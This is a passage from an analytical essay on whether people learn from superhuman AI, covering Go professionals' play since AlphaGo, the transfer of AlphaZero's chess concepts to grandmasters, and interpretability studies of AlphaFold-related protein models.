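Professionals began to play measurably better after 2016. In Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, the data are more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the team had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the win rate after both. The quality of the human's decision is

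100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

with win rates in percent. If KataGo's choice would give a 54% chance of winning and the player's choice gives 51%, the decision scores 97.

The average quality of professionals' moves changed little over the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. After allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game, Shin and colleagues put the increase at 0.60 percentage points of win rate per move. Each player makes 30 of the 60 moves they analysed, so the increase adds up to roughly 18 percentage points. Figures from a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale can be used to convert this into points on the board. On his computer, taking one point of compensation away from White at the start of a game lowers White's win rate from 60% to 44%, and he estimates that a one-point mistake early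 on usually lowers a player's win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. By that measure, professionals have gained one or two points on the board in the opening.

The figure is an average, so the gain could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few players. The band around the line in the team's graph shows only how uncertain that average is. Karlsson, an essayist, at first read the graph to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest of the pre-AI era, but he later corrected himself.

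Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. They compared each game with all the earlier ones and found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After 2016 this happened earlier in the game, and the quality of the novel moves went up. Their regression gives these averages, in percentage points of win rate, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI:

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
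|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be clearly worse than other moves, and now they are nearly as good. This gives limited support to the claim in the paper's title that AI improves decisions "by increasing novelty". A game has only one first novel move, so these make up about one in sixty of the moves in the data, and about 97% of the total improvement comes from the other moves. Leaving known sequences early might still lead to positions that people play better, but the regression doesn't test this, and the team lists the causal question as open.

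Using KataGo as the judge creates another problem, because a professional who has learned to choose the moves KataGo rates highly will score higher even where those ratings are wrong. The ratings are rarely wrong by much, except in positions like the rings that adversarial programs exploit, so most of the improvement is probably real. But the score only measures agreement with KataGo's ratings, and a player can choose a highly rated move without knowing the reasons for its rating.

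### New patterns in the corners

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied whole sequences of moves. Go players have standard sequences for playing in a corner, called *joseki*, that give both sides a fair share. Choi and colleagues defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight. They collected nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and compared those played before and after the release of Leela.

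The players quickly dropped their favourite patterns. One that had almost never occurred before became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7% of all patterns played. The combined share of the four most common patterns had stayed between 8% and 13% for about fifteen years, then rose to as much as 37%.

The team also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the patterns' shares. It equals the probability that two patterns picked at random are the same. The index rose from around 0.005 to 0.05, so the chance that two random games shared a pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

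KataGo and related programs also rate the new patterns as fairer to both sides than the old ones. Choi and colleagues therefore count them as new knowledge, though professionals' play became less varied as they gained it. The study has no comparison group of players without access to a program, but the timing of the change, after such a long stable period, makes other causes unlikely.

The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that stronger players are better able to work out why a pattern is good, since the program doesn't explain it, and so use it with more confidence. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if the top players simply spent more hours with the program or had better memories, because an eight-move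 pattern is easy to memorize without understanding it.

These data would not include Move 37, because it was not part of a corner pattern. Short, repeatable sequences were the part of machine play that spread most visibly through professional Go.

### Memorised or understood?

The evidence fits two explanations. Professionals may have absorbed some of the machine's concepts without being able to put them into words, as people learn to recognise a face. Or they may have memorised many good moves and understood little more than before.

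Players' own accounts describe imitation more than understanding. Fanatical Futurist (2026) describes professionals who train to copy AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning. Michelle Kim interviewed several professionals for MIT Technology Review in February 2026, and *Article* (towforce, 2026) reproduces passages from her report on a computer-chess forum. One leading player told her that AI "seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension" and that learning from it is less a matter of rational thought. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, learned Go as an art and doesn't think copying from an answer key can be art.

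The first player's remark fits either reading. People who learn a concept through practice often can't state it, and professionals had strong intuitions about Go long before they had programs to learn from. Being unable to explain a move is therefore weak evidence that a player has only memorised it.

How often a player matches the machine's choice is also a weak measure of understanding. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, does so more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. In Shin and colleagues' data, about 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the data covered only the first 60 moves of each game and included games from 1950 onwards, so the two figures may measure different things. A player can also miss the machine's first choice and lose little or nothing, because many opening positions offer several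 moves of nearly equal value.

Shin and colleagues ran several tests for memorisation. When they removed all the moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining 60% had still improved. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices had also improved, even though such a departure should interrupt any sequence that both players had memorised. The team then split the opening into blocks of ten moves and found improvement in moves 21 to 50 as well. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players can't have memorised the right answer to the whole position.

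To test whether professionals were only copying novel moves from their programs, they generated 600,000 moves of AI play and added them to the records as if they had been played before 2016. If professionals were only copying, many of their moves should no longer have counted as novel, but the increase in novelty hardly changed.

tuesdaybornwhale (2025), in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, replies that most of these tests suit chess better than Go. In chess the whole position matters to the next decision, so a new move really can take both players out of what they know. In the opening of a Go game, the players fill in the corners and sides one at a time, and what happens in one area barely affects the others at first. They memorise each local pattern separately. He gives a position from one of his own practice games that had been new to a database of 80,000 games since move 7. At move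 36, neither player had yet made a move that he hadn't memorised in its local setting.

The same objection applies to the other tests. He estimates that an early position usually has more than ten moves that both humans and AI like about equally. Experts know these alternatives and the replies to them, so they can be playing from memory even when they depart from KataGo's first choice or answer an opponent who has left KataGo's line. By his count, he makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game.

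His objection shows that the tests can't rule out local memorisation, but not that memorisation produced the improvement. A player also has to choose which pattern suits the rest of the board, and getting better at this would raise scores in all the same tests.

Play after move 60 should show whether professionals have absorbed general concepts from AI or only memorised its moves, because by then the local fights have merged and nobody can have memorised the position. If they had absorbed the concepts, their play should have improved there too. An earlier study by members of Shin's team found no such improvement. Shin and colleagues give this as their reason for stopping at move 60 in their 2023 paper, and note that learning from AI seems concentrated in the early game. A Go game lasts around 240 moves, and tuesdaybornwhale says most of the decisive ones come after move 60. tuesdaybornwhale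 concludes that people copy AI's patterns but don't understand them well enough to play better in the parts of the game that matter most.

This is the best evidence for memorisation, and Choi and colleagues unintentionally add to it. They found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation is of little use. The extra time would probably improve their moves there even if they had learned nothing.

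However, the measure may miss improvement late in the game. A small mistake changes the win rate more when the game is close than when one side is far ahead. A player with a 10% chance of winning, for example, can't lose 15 percentage points. If both players now finish the opening closer to even, as Choi and colleagues' fairer patterns suggest, a one-point error at move 80 lowers the win rate more than it used to. Professionals could therefore be making smaller errors without their results on this measure improving. Measuring errors by the points lost in the game's score, which KataGo can estimate, would avoid most of this problem.

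Morse offers some evidence that players have learned principles as well as sequences. He says AI taught professionals that they can break off almost any pattern midway and play elsewhere if the rest of the board makes that worth more. He considers this lesson more important than the new patterns that people expected them to simply copy. It can be stated in one sentence and applies even to patterns that AI never showed anyone. He thinks the opening now depends less on long sequences than it did before AI, and more on such principles. 세계일보 gives a less optimistic account, describing many of AI's moves as still hard for people to interpret. It cites an official of the Korean Go association, who says that fights in the centre have become more common because players can't follow AI's line all the way, and the fighting often starts where they leave it.

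### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 showed how well a top professional can play after such a line ends. He played three games with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two.

That was much better than professionals usually do. Morse estimates that FineArt, another superhuman program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals with the same handicap, and when it loses, it usually loses by half a point or slightly more. The one or two points that professionals have gained in the opening are small compared with a deficit of that size.

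Memorisation clearly helped Shin in the second game. KataGo chose a very complicated joseki that would be very hard for anyone seeing it for the first time, and Shin played it perfectly because he had already learned the correct replies from KataGo. But the game lasted 290 moves, and he also held his own in a fight late in the middle game, where he could not have prepared his replies. 세계일보's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026) reports that he won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points, so he lost only about 7 points of his starting advantage over the whole game. Morse thinks he gave up some of those points on purpose to keep the position simple.

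These were three games by one exceptional player, and the organisers had switched off KataGo's special mode for handicap games and its ability to search for moves during the opponent's turn. Simplifying while ahead is also a sensible strategy against any stronger opponent, and it doesn't require machine concepts. The match is good evidence that Shin can play very well in positions he hasn't memorised, but weaker evidence that he learned to do so from AI, because he might have been nearly as good in the middle game without it.

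Lee Sedol has no doubt that the best players have improved. In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), he calls the difference between himself and Shin one of "heaven and earth" and says Go has shown that people's abilities rise faster the more they understand and learn from AI. But Lee is generous in his judgment, and young players were overtaking old champions long before AI.

Shin's commentaries on his own championship games are stronger evidence of understanding. According to Morse, he sometimes gives KataGo's recommended move, then says he believes it is an error and another move is correct. Somebody who had only memorised KataGo's answers would have no basis for disagreeing with them. If KataGo then recommended Shin's move after a much longer search, that would show he had judged the position for himself.

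Researchers could check move 37 in a similar way by searching professional games since 2016 for fifth-line shoulder hits in the middle game and having KataGo estimate how many points each one gained or lost. They would also need the positions in which KataGo recommended the shoulder hit but the player chose another move. If professionals now play the shoulder hit where it works and avoid it where it doesn't, in positions nobody has seen before, they have learned the concept, whether or not anyone can explain it.

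## Can a superhuman chess program's concepts be found and taught?

Go players have had to work out KataGo's reasons from its moves. For chess, DeepMind researchers examined AlphaZero's network directly. They first checked whether it contains concepts that chess players already use. They then searched it for concepts that players lack, and tried to teach some of those to four grandmasters.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

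Any human concepts in AlphaZero's network must have come from self-play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for well over a hundred such concepts. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores that the chess engine Stockfish 8 computes for ideas its programmers took from human chess, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

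The team ran positions from human games through the network and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. For each concept, they used a probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activations trained to predict the concept's value, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. If the probe predicts king safety well, that layer contains information about king safety in an easily readable form.

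They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in its million steps of training. For many concepts, the probes were inaccurate until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. In the later versions, accuracy typically rose over the first ten or so of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off.

The team also used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, contributed to the prediction from step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility carried little weight until about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the relative piece values implicit in AlphaZero's evaluations were close to the ones beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reviewed games between early versions before seeing the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000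 misjudged material, the one from step 32,000 valued it soundly, and later ones improved mainly at evaluating attacks on the king.

This supports automatic convergence up to a point, because a program trained without human data came to share many concepts with human players. But probes are easy to over-interpret. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers are biased towards finding exciting, human-like properties in models, and they list probing among the methods affected by this bias. McGrath and colleagues guarded against one common mistake by running the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, where accuracy was usually low. A successful probe still doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the information. For example, the team could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from AlphaZero's early layers, but it contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation.

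AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from people's. In games recorded between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted the alternatives later. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, then narrowed them down.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero produced different preferences. Against the Ruy Lopez opening, two runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move called the Berlin defence, and two others gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Many players consider these replies equally good, so some of the differences between AlphaZero's play and human play may be accidents of training rather than signs of superhuman knowledge.

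McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what happens in the later layers. Accuracy levelled off around the tenth layer, so they inferred that later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list. They also broke the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, and most of the patterns from later layers remain unexplained. After training step 100,000, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers.

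*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar decline with depth in another chess network. Three kinds of probe found human concepts clearly in its early layers and less clearly in the deeper ones, which the paper takes as a sign of tension between good play and representations that people can interpret. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers only have to produce a move, so the network may discard information it has already used. A drop in probe accuracy shows that a human concept has become harder to read, but it would take separate evidence to show that an alien concept has replaced it.

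### Comparing the lines AlphaZero chose and rejected

By 2019, chess writers had identified some patterns in AlphaZero's games, such as how often it advanced the pawns at the edge of the board. But people who learn this way mostly notice what their existing concepts allow them to notice. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) therefore describes a search for concepts that doesn't start from human labels.

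Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's representation, and they look for concepts that motivate a plan over several moves. In driving, being on a motorway is a concept that applies to a single moment, whereas accelerating only makes sense over a sequence of moments. They call the second kind of concept dynamic.

AlphaZero's tree search supplies the raw material, because from any position it ends up preferring one line of play to others. The team assumes that the chosen line contains more of some concept than a rejected line, for instance more active pieces. They record the activations at each step of both lines and look for the vector *v* that solves

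minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth *t*,

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations *t* moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those *t* moves into the rejected one. The product v·z is the concept's score, which they get by multiplying each activation by its weight in *v* and adding up the results. The chosen line must therefore score at least as high as the rejected one all the way along. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

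The expression ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it pushes most weights to zero, which fits the idea that a concept contains nothing superfluous. As written, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros meets every condition and has the smallest possible sum. Any working version therefore needs a further condition, such as a minimum difference between the two scores.

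Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. A vector with all its weight on the second activation would rank the lines correctly, since 5 is more than 3, and a vector with only a negative weight on the third would too. The team can't choose between these vectors from one comparison, so it adds more rejected lines, including some that branch off later.

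Schut and colleagues mainly used a layer with 16,384 activations, and their lines are only five or ten positions deep, so many vectors could fit. They expect some or many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position. To improve their chances of finding advanced concepts, they kept only positions in which the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version, rated 75 Elo points lower, preferred different moves. This left 3,974 positions from 1,308 games of self-play.

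The researchers also tried the optimisation on concepts that people had already labelled. In the layer they mainly used, the vectors satisfied the conditions on 99% of test cases for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for a collection of strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations towards a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because changing the activations changed the moves. But these were human themes, so the result doesn't show that the new vectors also influence AlphaZero's play.

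### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Schut and colleagues then tested whether another program could learn each concept. For every vector they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's chosen line again scores at least as high as a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but whose top move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

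For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they present, the student improved much more with the prototypes than with the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors, which Schut and colleagues attribute to their rule for choosing a student that doesn't yet know the concept. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly all of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. A vector could have been removed because the student already played those positions too well, or because the vector was noise. The student is also a version of AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher, so people may be unable to learn a concept that passes this test and might easily learn one that fails it.

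The team then filtered the remaining vectors for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first *k* directions of each set, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 passed the teaching test and about 17 passed both tests.

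They compared the two sets of games as a whole by calculating the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to express them all:

| | Board input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into a part that evaluates the position (layers 20 and 21) and a part that proposes moves (layer 23). AlphaZero's games fill 412 more directions in this layer than human games do, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero has some concepts humans lack, the set they call M−H.

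The evidence is fairly weak. AlphaZero's games might span more directions only because they contain stranger positions. Schut and colleagues reply that the two sets of games have almost the same rank at the input, before the network processes them. But input rank mostly reflects which pieces ever stand on which squares, and two sets can match on that even if one contains far more unusual combinations of pieces.

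Both rows also describe AlphaZero's network. The first row measures how that network responds to grandmasters' positions, not what grandmasters know. They may understand a plan but rarely play it because it is risky or their opponents avoid it.

The novelty filter has a similar weakness. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage in reconstructing them. The team could measure this advantage by taking vectors for familiar human ideas from the same games and counting how many the filter classifies as new.

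### The test on four grandmasters

The preprint's acknowledgements name Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave as participants, but the results don't identify who scored what. Each player worked at home, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 1, they spent two hours choosing moves and writing down their thoughts. In phase 2, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, unless their reasoning was incorrect.

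Schut and colleagues report that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the phase 1 puzzles again in phase 2. Each score rests on between 12 and 16:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

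The last percentage fits 7 out of 16. The published paper gives 7 out of 15, which is 47%.

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, a gain of 11, five of which came from one player. A player with a constant one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle would, by luck, improve by two or more on a second set of 12 about a quarter of the time. But if nobody had learned anything, all four scores would rise less than one time in 16.

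Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to fit the counts. Even if the two falls were one puzzle each and the gains were as even as possible, it would be at least about 0.32, putting the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The players probably did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

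### One concept learned and one missed

One player solved none of the four puzzles for a concept in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, partly by exploiting tactical weaknesses.

In one of the phase 1 puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3, where the grandmaster had put it, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and carries on developing. This leaves White better, but only because Black's pawn is on h6; otherwise White would be lost.

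In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that stopped a black knight from advancing and prepared a pawn push in front of White's own king. Such a push normally exposes the king to attack, and the grandmaster called the plan "not natural".

In phase 3, the same player found a bishop move that forces a black rook into passive defense before White starts play on the other side of the board. The player also found a bishop move for Black that prevents an important pawn advance.

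The published paper concedes that the link between these four moves is "perhaps not immediately clear". The moves all prepare for later play, and several limit what the opponent can do, which chess players already call prophylaxis. If AlphaZero has a more specific idea that unites these positions, nobody has managed to state it. Kim's definition requires a concept to be minimal, and this description doesn't show that AlphaZero's concept is minimal, because it would fit a good deal of strong chess.

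The team also looked for statistical links between the new vectors and labelled human concepts. This vector's strongest links were to space and to recapturing pieces. But 29% of all possible links between the vectors they analysed passed the test, so a single link is only weak evidence of a concept's meaning.

One grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involves giving up material for space. In phase 1 the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance near White's king. After seeing the program's analysis, the grandmaster explained that White was a pawn down but Black had no active moves and White could take its time. The grandmaster had missed a subtle queen move later in the line.

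In phase 3 the player considered AlphaZero's move, another pawn advance, and rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

Here, the player could explain in phase 1 why space was worth a pawn but didn't trust the same trade in an unfamiliar position. The player lacked AlphaZero's judgement of how much the space was worth. Looking at the puzzles generally, Schut and colleagues similarly suspect that human players judge a position by rules of thumb, such as completing development and getting the king to safety, whereas AlphaZero switches more freely between plans and puts less weight on material.

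If that is right, much of the M−H they found consists of familiar ideas given different priorities. This would be new reasoning with old knowledge, a milder gap than one made of ideas people have never had. A new word wouldn't close this gap, because players already have words for space and material.

### Learning a concept or learning AlphaZero's taste

As a control, the team also trained the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This let them separate learning a concept from learning to play more like AlphaZero. The grandmasters had no such control, because none of them studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the phase 3 test.

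This matters because studying a dozen of the program's solutions can teach a player lessons that apply to any of its puzzles. The team chose positions in which even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero picked a different move, so an obvious answer is often wrong. A player might also notice that AlphaZero often plays slow moves and sometimes gives up a pawn to make its pieces more active. Either lesson could raise the player's phase 3 score even if the player hasn't learned the concept being taught.

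Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They argue that top players are less likely to need the prompt because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas. That is reasonable, but the player with the largest gain solved none of the first 12 puzzles and five of the later ones. That improvement could come from learning several concepts in an hour, or from realising what kind of answer AlphaZero tends to give.

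Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct is also a problem when other moves are viable. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred a different rook move or a king move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many other moves were viable, which made the puzzle uninformative.

In another position AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster considered this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero trains against itself, so its training doesn't favor drawn positions that a human opponent might misplay. "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play," the grandmaster said. Practical play belongs in the diagram's H−M region, which holds human concepts that the machine lacks, but a player who applied it here would not have got the point.

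The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In phase 3, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another. Schut and colleagues think the players may have learned the idea but fallen back on more familiar strategies.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and add that puzzle difficulty may have varied between the phases. In the published paper, they call the result a proof of concept and call for a larger study before anyone draws statistical conclusions. Later work sometimes omits that caution. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the study as having identified "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans".

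Other researchers have applied the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Their paper, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers can then inspect the entries one at a time, and the paper derives a taxonomy of strategic features this way.

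Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with grandmasters. DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games, but the puzzles from the study are public. Another team could give these puzzles to a larger group of strong players and have half study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions instead. If both halves improved equally in phase 3, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the individual concepts.

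### Concepts that never reached the grandmasters

Even a clear result from that experiment would apply only to concepts that passed the filters. Schut and colleagues looked for sparse vectors in a few layers and assumed that a single concept explains each plan. Their method would miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way, or a plan that depends on several concepts. The share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people couldn't learn is therefore still unknown.

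Some of AlphaZero's concepts may be understandable but of little use to a human player. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen to a far corner and kept the queens on the board while Black prepared an attack on White's king. The move works only because of a tactical defence a few moves later. The grandmaster understood the defence after seeing AlphaZero's analysis and called it "a very nice idea which is quite hard to spot", but would have been worried about keeping the queens on.

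Schut and colleagues attribute this to computing capacity, since AlphaZero can check such lines far more deeply than a person can. The move fails one of Michie's two tests for a program, because a person can understand it but can't reliably carry out the calculation behind it. A player who learned to copy AlphaZero's bold play without being able to calculate as deeply would probably lose more games.

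## Can biologists read what AlphaFold has learned?

Grandmasters could try out AlphaZero's ideas on new puzzles. Nobody predicts a protein's shape by eye, so researchers who study the internals of a structure predictor have to compare what they find with known chemistry and laboratory results.

Most of them have examined the inner workings of models related to AlphaFold. OpenFold reimplements AlphaFold 2. Boltz-1 follows the design of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. ESMFold doesn't use an alignment of evolutionarily related sequences and instead starts from ESM-2, a language model that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Like AlphaFold 2, all three keep a sequence table and a pairwise table, and refine them in a long series of blocks called the folding trunk.

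### Turning a helix into a hairpin

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the trunk determines the shape of a short stretch of protein. They chose two common shapes, the alpha helix, which is a coil, and the beta hairpin, which is two side-by-side strands joined by a short loop.

Their method was activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see their effect. In some trials, the donor protein contained a hairpin and the target protein had two helices joined by a turn. The team ran the donor through the trunk and saved the values for its hairpin, then ran the target and replaced the values for a stretch of 15 to 20 residues with the saved ones. If the network then predicted a hairpin there, the copied values were enough to determine the shape. Other trials used a helix donor and a hairpin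 target.

In roughly 10,000 trials on 200 target proteins, overwriting both tables in all 48 blocks gave the target the donor's shape about 40% of the time. The team kept these roughly 4,000 successful pairs and overwrote one table in one block at a time. Copying the sequence table worked only in the first eight blocks, and best in the first, where about 40% of the selected pairs (16% of all trials) still changed shape. Copying the pairwise table worked only from about block 25 onwards. The information that decides the shape therefore starts in the sequence table and moves to the pairwise table. When the team blocked the route between the tables in the early blocks, copying no longer transferred the hairpin.

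Some of what the models have learned is chemistry. Certain amino acids carry a positive or negative charge, and opposite charges on facing strands help to hold a hairpin together. To find a direction for charge, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average representation of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones. Shifting one helix's representation towards positive and its neighbour's towards negative in the early blocks produced hairpins in all three models. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms further apart, as repulsion would.

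In the late blocks, the pairwise table works much like a map of distances. A probe could predict the distance between two residues from their entry, accounting for about 90% of the variation (an R² of about 0.9). Shifting the entries for two helices towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms, typical of facing strands, also produced hairpins.

The three models' pairwise tables are similar enough to be partly interchangeable. The team fitted a linear conversion from one model's numbers to another's and repeated the transplants into ESMFold. In the best late block, transplants from ESMFold itself succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with 15% from OpenFold and 10% from Boltz-1.

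The three models converge on distances between residues, which people understand, and this gives some support to automatic convergence. But distances are what we would most expect to find, because all three models are trained to reproduce experimental structures, and a full set of distances between residues fixes a structure almost completely. The 0.9 figure also depends on the test, since another team's similar probe on ESMFold's last block reached only 0.67.

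The charge result is more informative because the models were not trained to predict charge. But Lu and colleagues built their charge direction from the identities of the amino acids. A model that had only learned which amino acids tend to face each other in known hairpins would probably respond the same way as one that had learned about attraction and repulsion. The experiments also covered only short, local shapes, and the models gave the altered structures low confidence scores.

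### Naming the features inside ESMFold

Lu and colleagues chose to look for charge and distance. Researchers who want to start from the network's own features can use a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary-learning method that others applied to Leela Chess Zero.

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for ESM-2, the language model that feeds ESMFold. They compared its features with 476 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand. Features from the 3-billion-parameter version matched 233 of them reasonably well, compared with 72 or 95 for an 8-million-parameter version, depending on the type of autoencoder.

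One feature tracked how strongly residues avoid water. When the team turned it down, ESMFold predicted a structure for myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein, with 31.5% more of its surface exposed to water from the same input sequence. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods might have had the same effect.

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) extended the method to ESMFold's trunk. Their dictionaries for five of its 48 blocks contained 8,567 working features. A reasoning language model briefly labelled each feature, for example "Leucine" or "Long-range tertiary contact", based on the residues or residue pairs that activated it most.

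Of the pairwise features that Liu and colleagues could classify as concerning either geometry or sequence, 91% concerned geometry. They also measured how much the trunk adds to what ESM-2 already contains, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the trunk's features raised the score for whether two residues touch from 0.636 to 0.954, but the score for whether a residue is buried inside the protein stayed at 0.827. These results suggest that the language model already supplies most of what can be read about single residues, while the trunk works out how they fit together.

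The team then estimated how much each feature in one block contributes to each feature in a later block, and treated every strong contribution as an edge in a circuit. Known biochemistry supports about 73% of the edges. For example, one edge runs from a leucine feature to a feature for residues that are far apart in the sequence but about 12 ångströms apart in space. This makes sense because leucine tends to sit inside a protein, where distant parts of the chain meet.

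The 73% comes from an automatic comparison of labels, and no biochemist judged each edge. Each amino acid has a list of keywords, and an edge from leucine counts as supported if the other label contains a word such as "pack", "core" or "long-range". The rules for broader categories can be very lenient. Under the two tables combined, a feature in the category "contact" passes whichever of the four specific kinds of geometry the other feature describes. Liu and colleagues don't report how many randomly paired labels would pass, so it is hard to say how impressive 73% is.

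The other 27% could have several causes:

- **Gaps in the rules.** The rules reject an edge from a turn to a long-range contact, because a turn is local and the contact spans the protein. A structural biologist might accept it, since turns help to decide which distant parts of a chain can meet.
- **Missing signs.** One rejected edge runs from a helix contact to valine, an amino acid that disfavours helices. If the helix feature makes the valine feature weaker, the edge agrees with chemistry, but the comparison uses only the labels and can't detect this.
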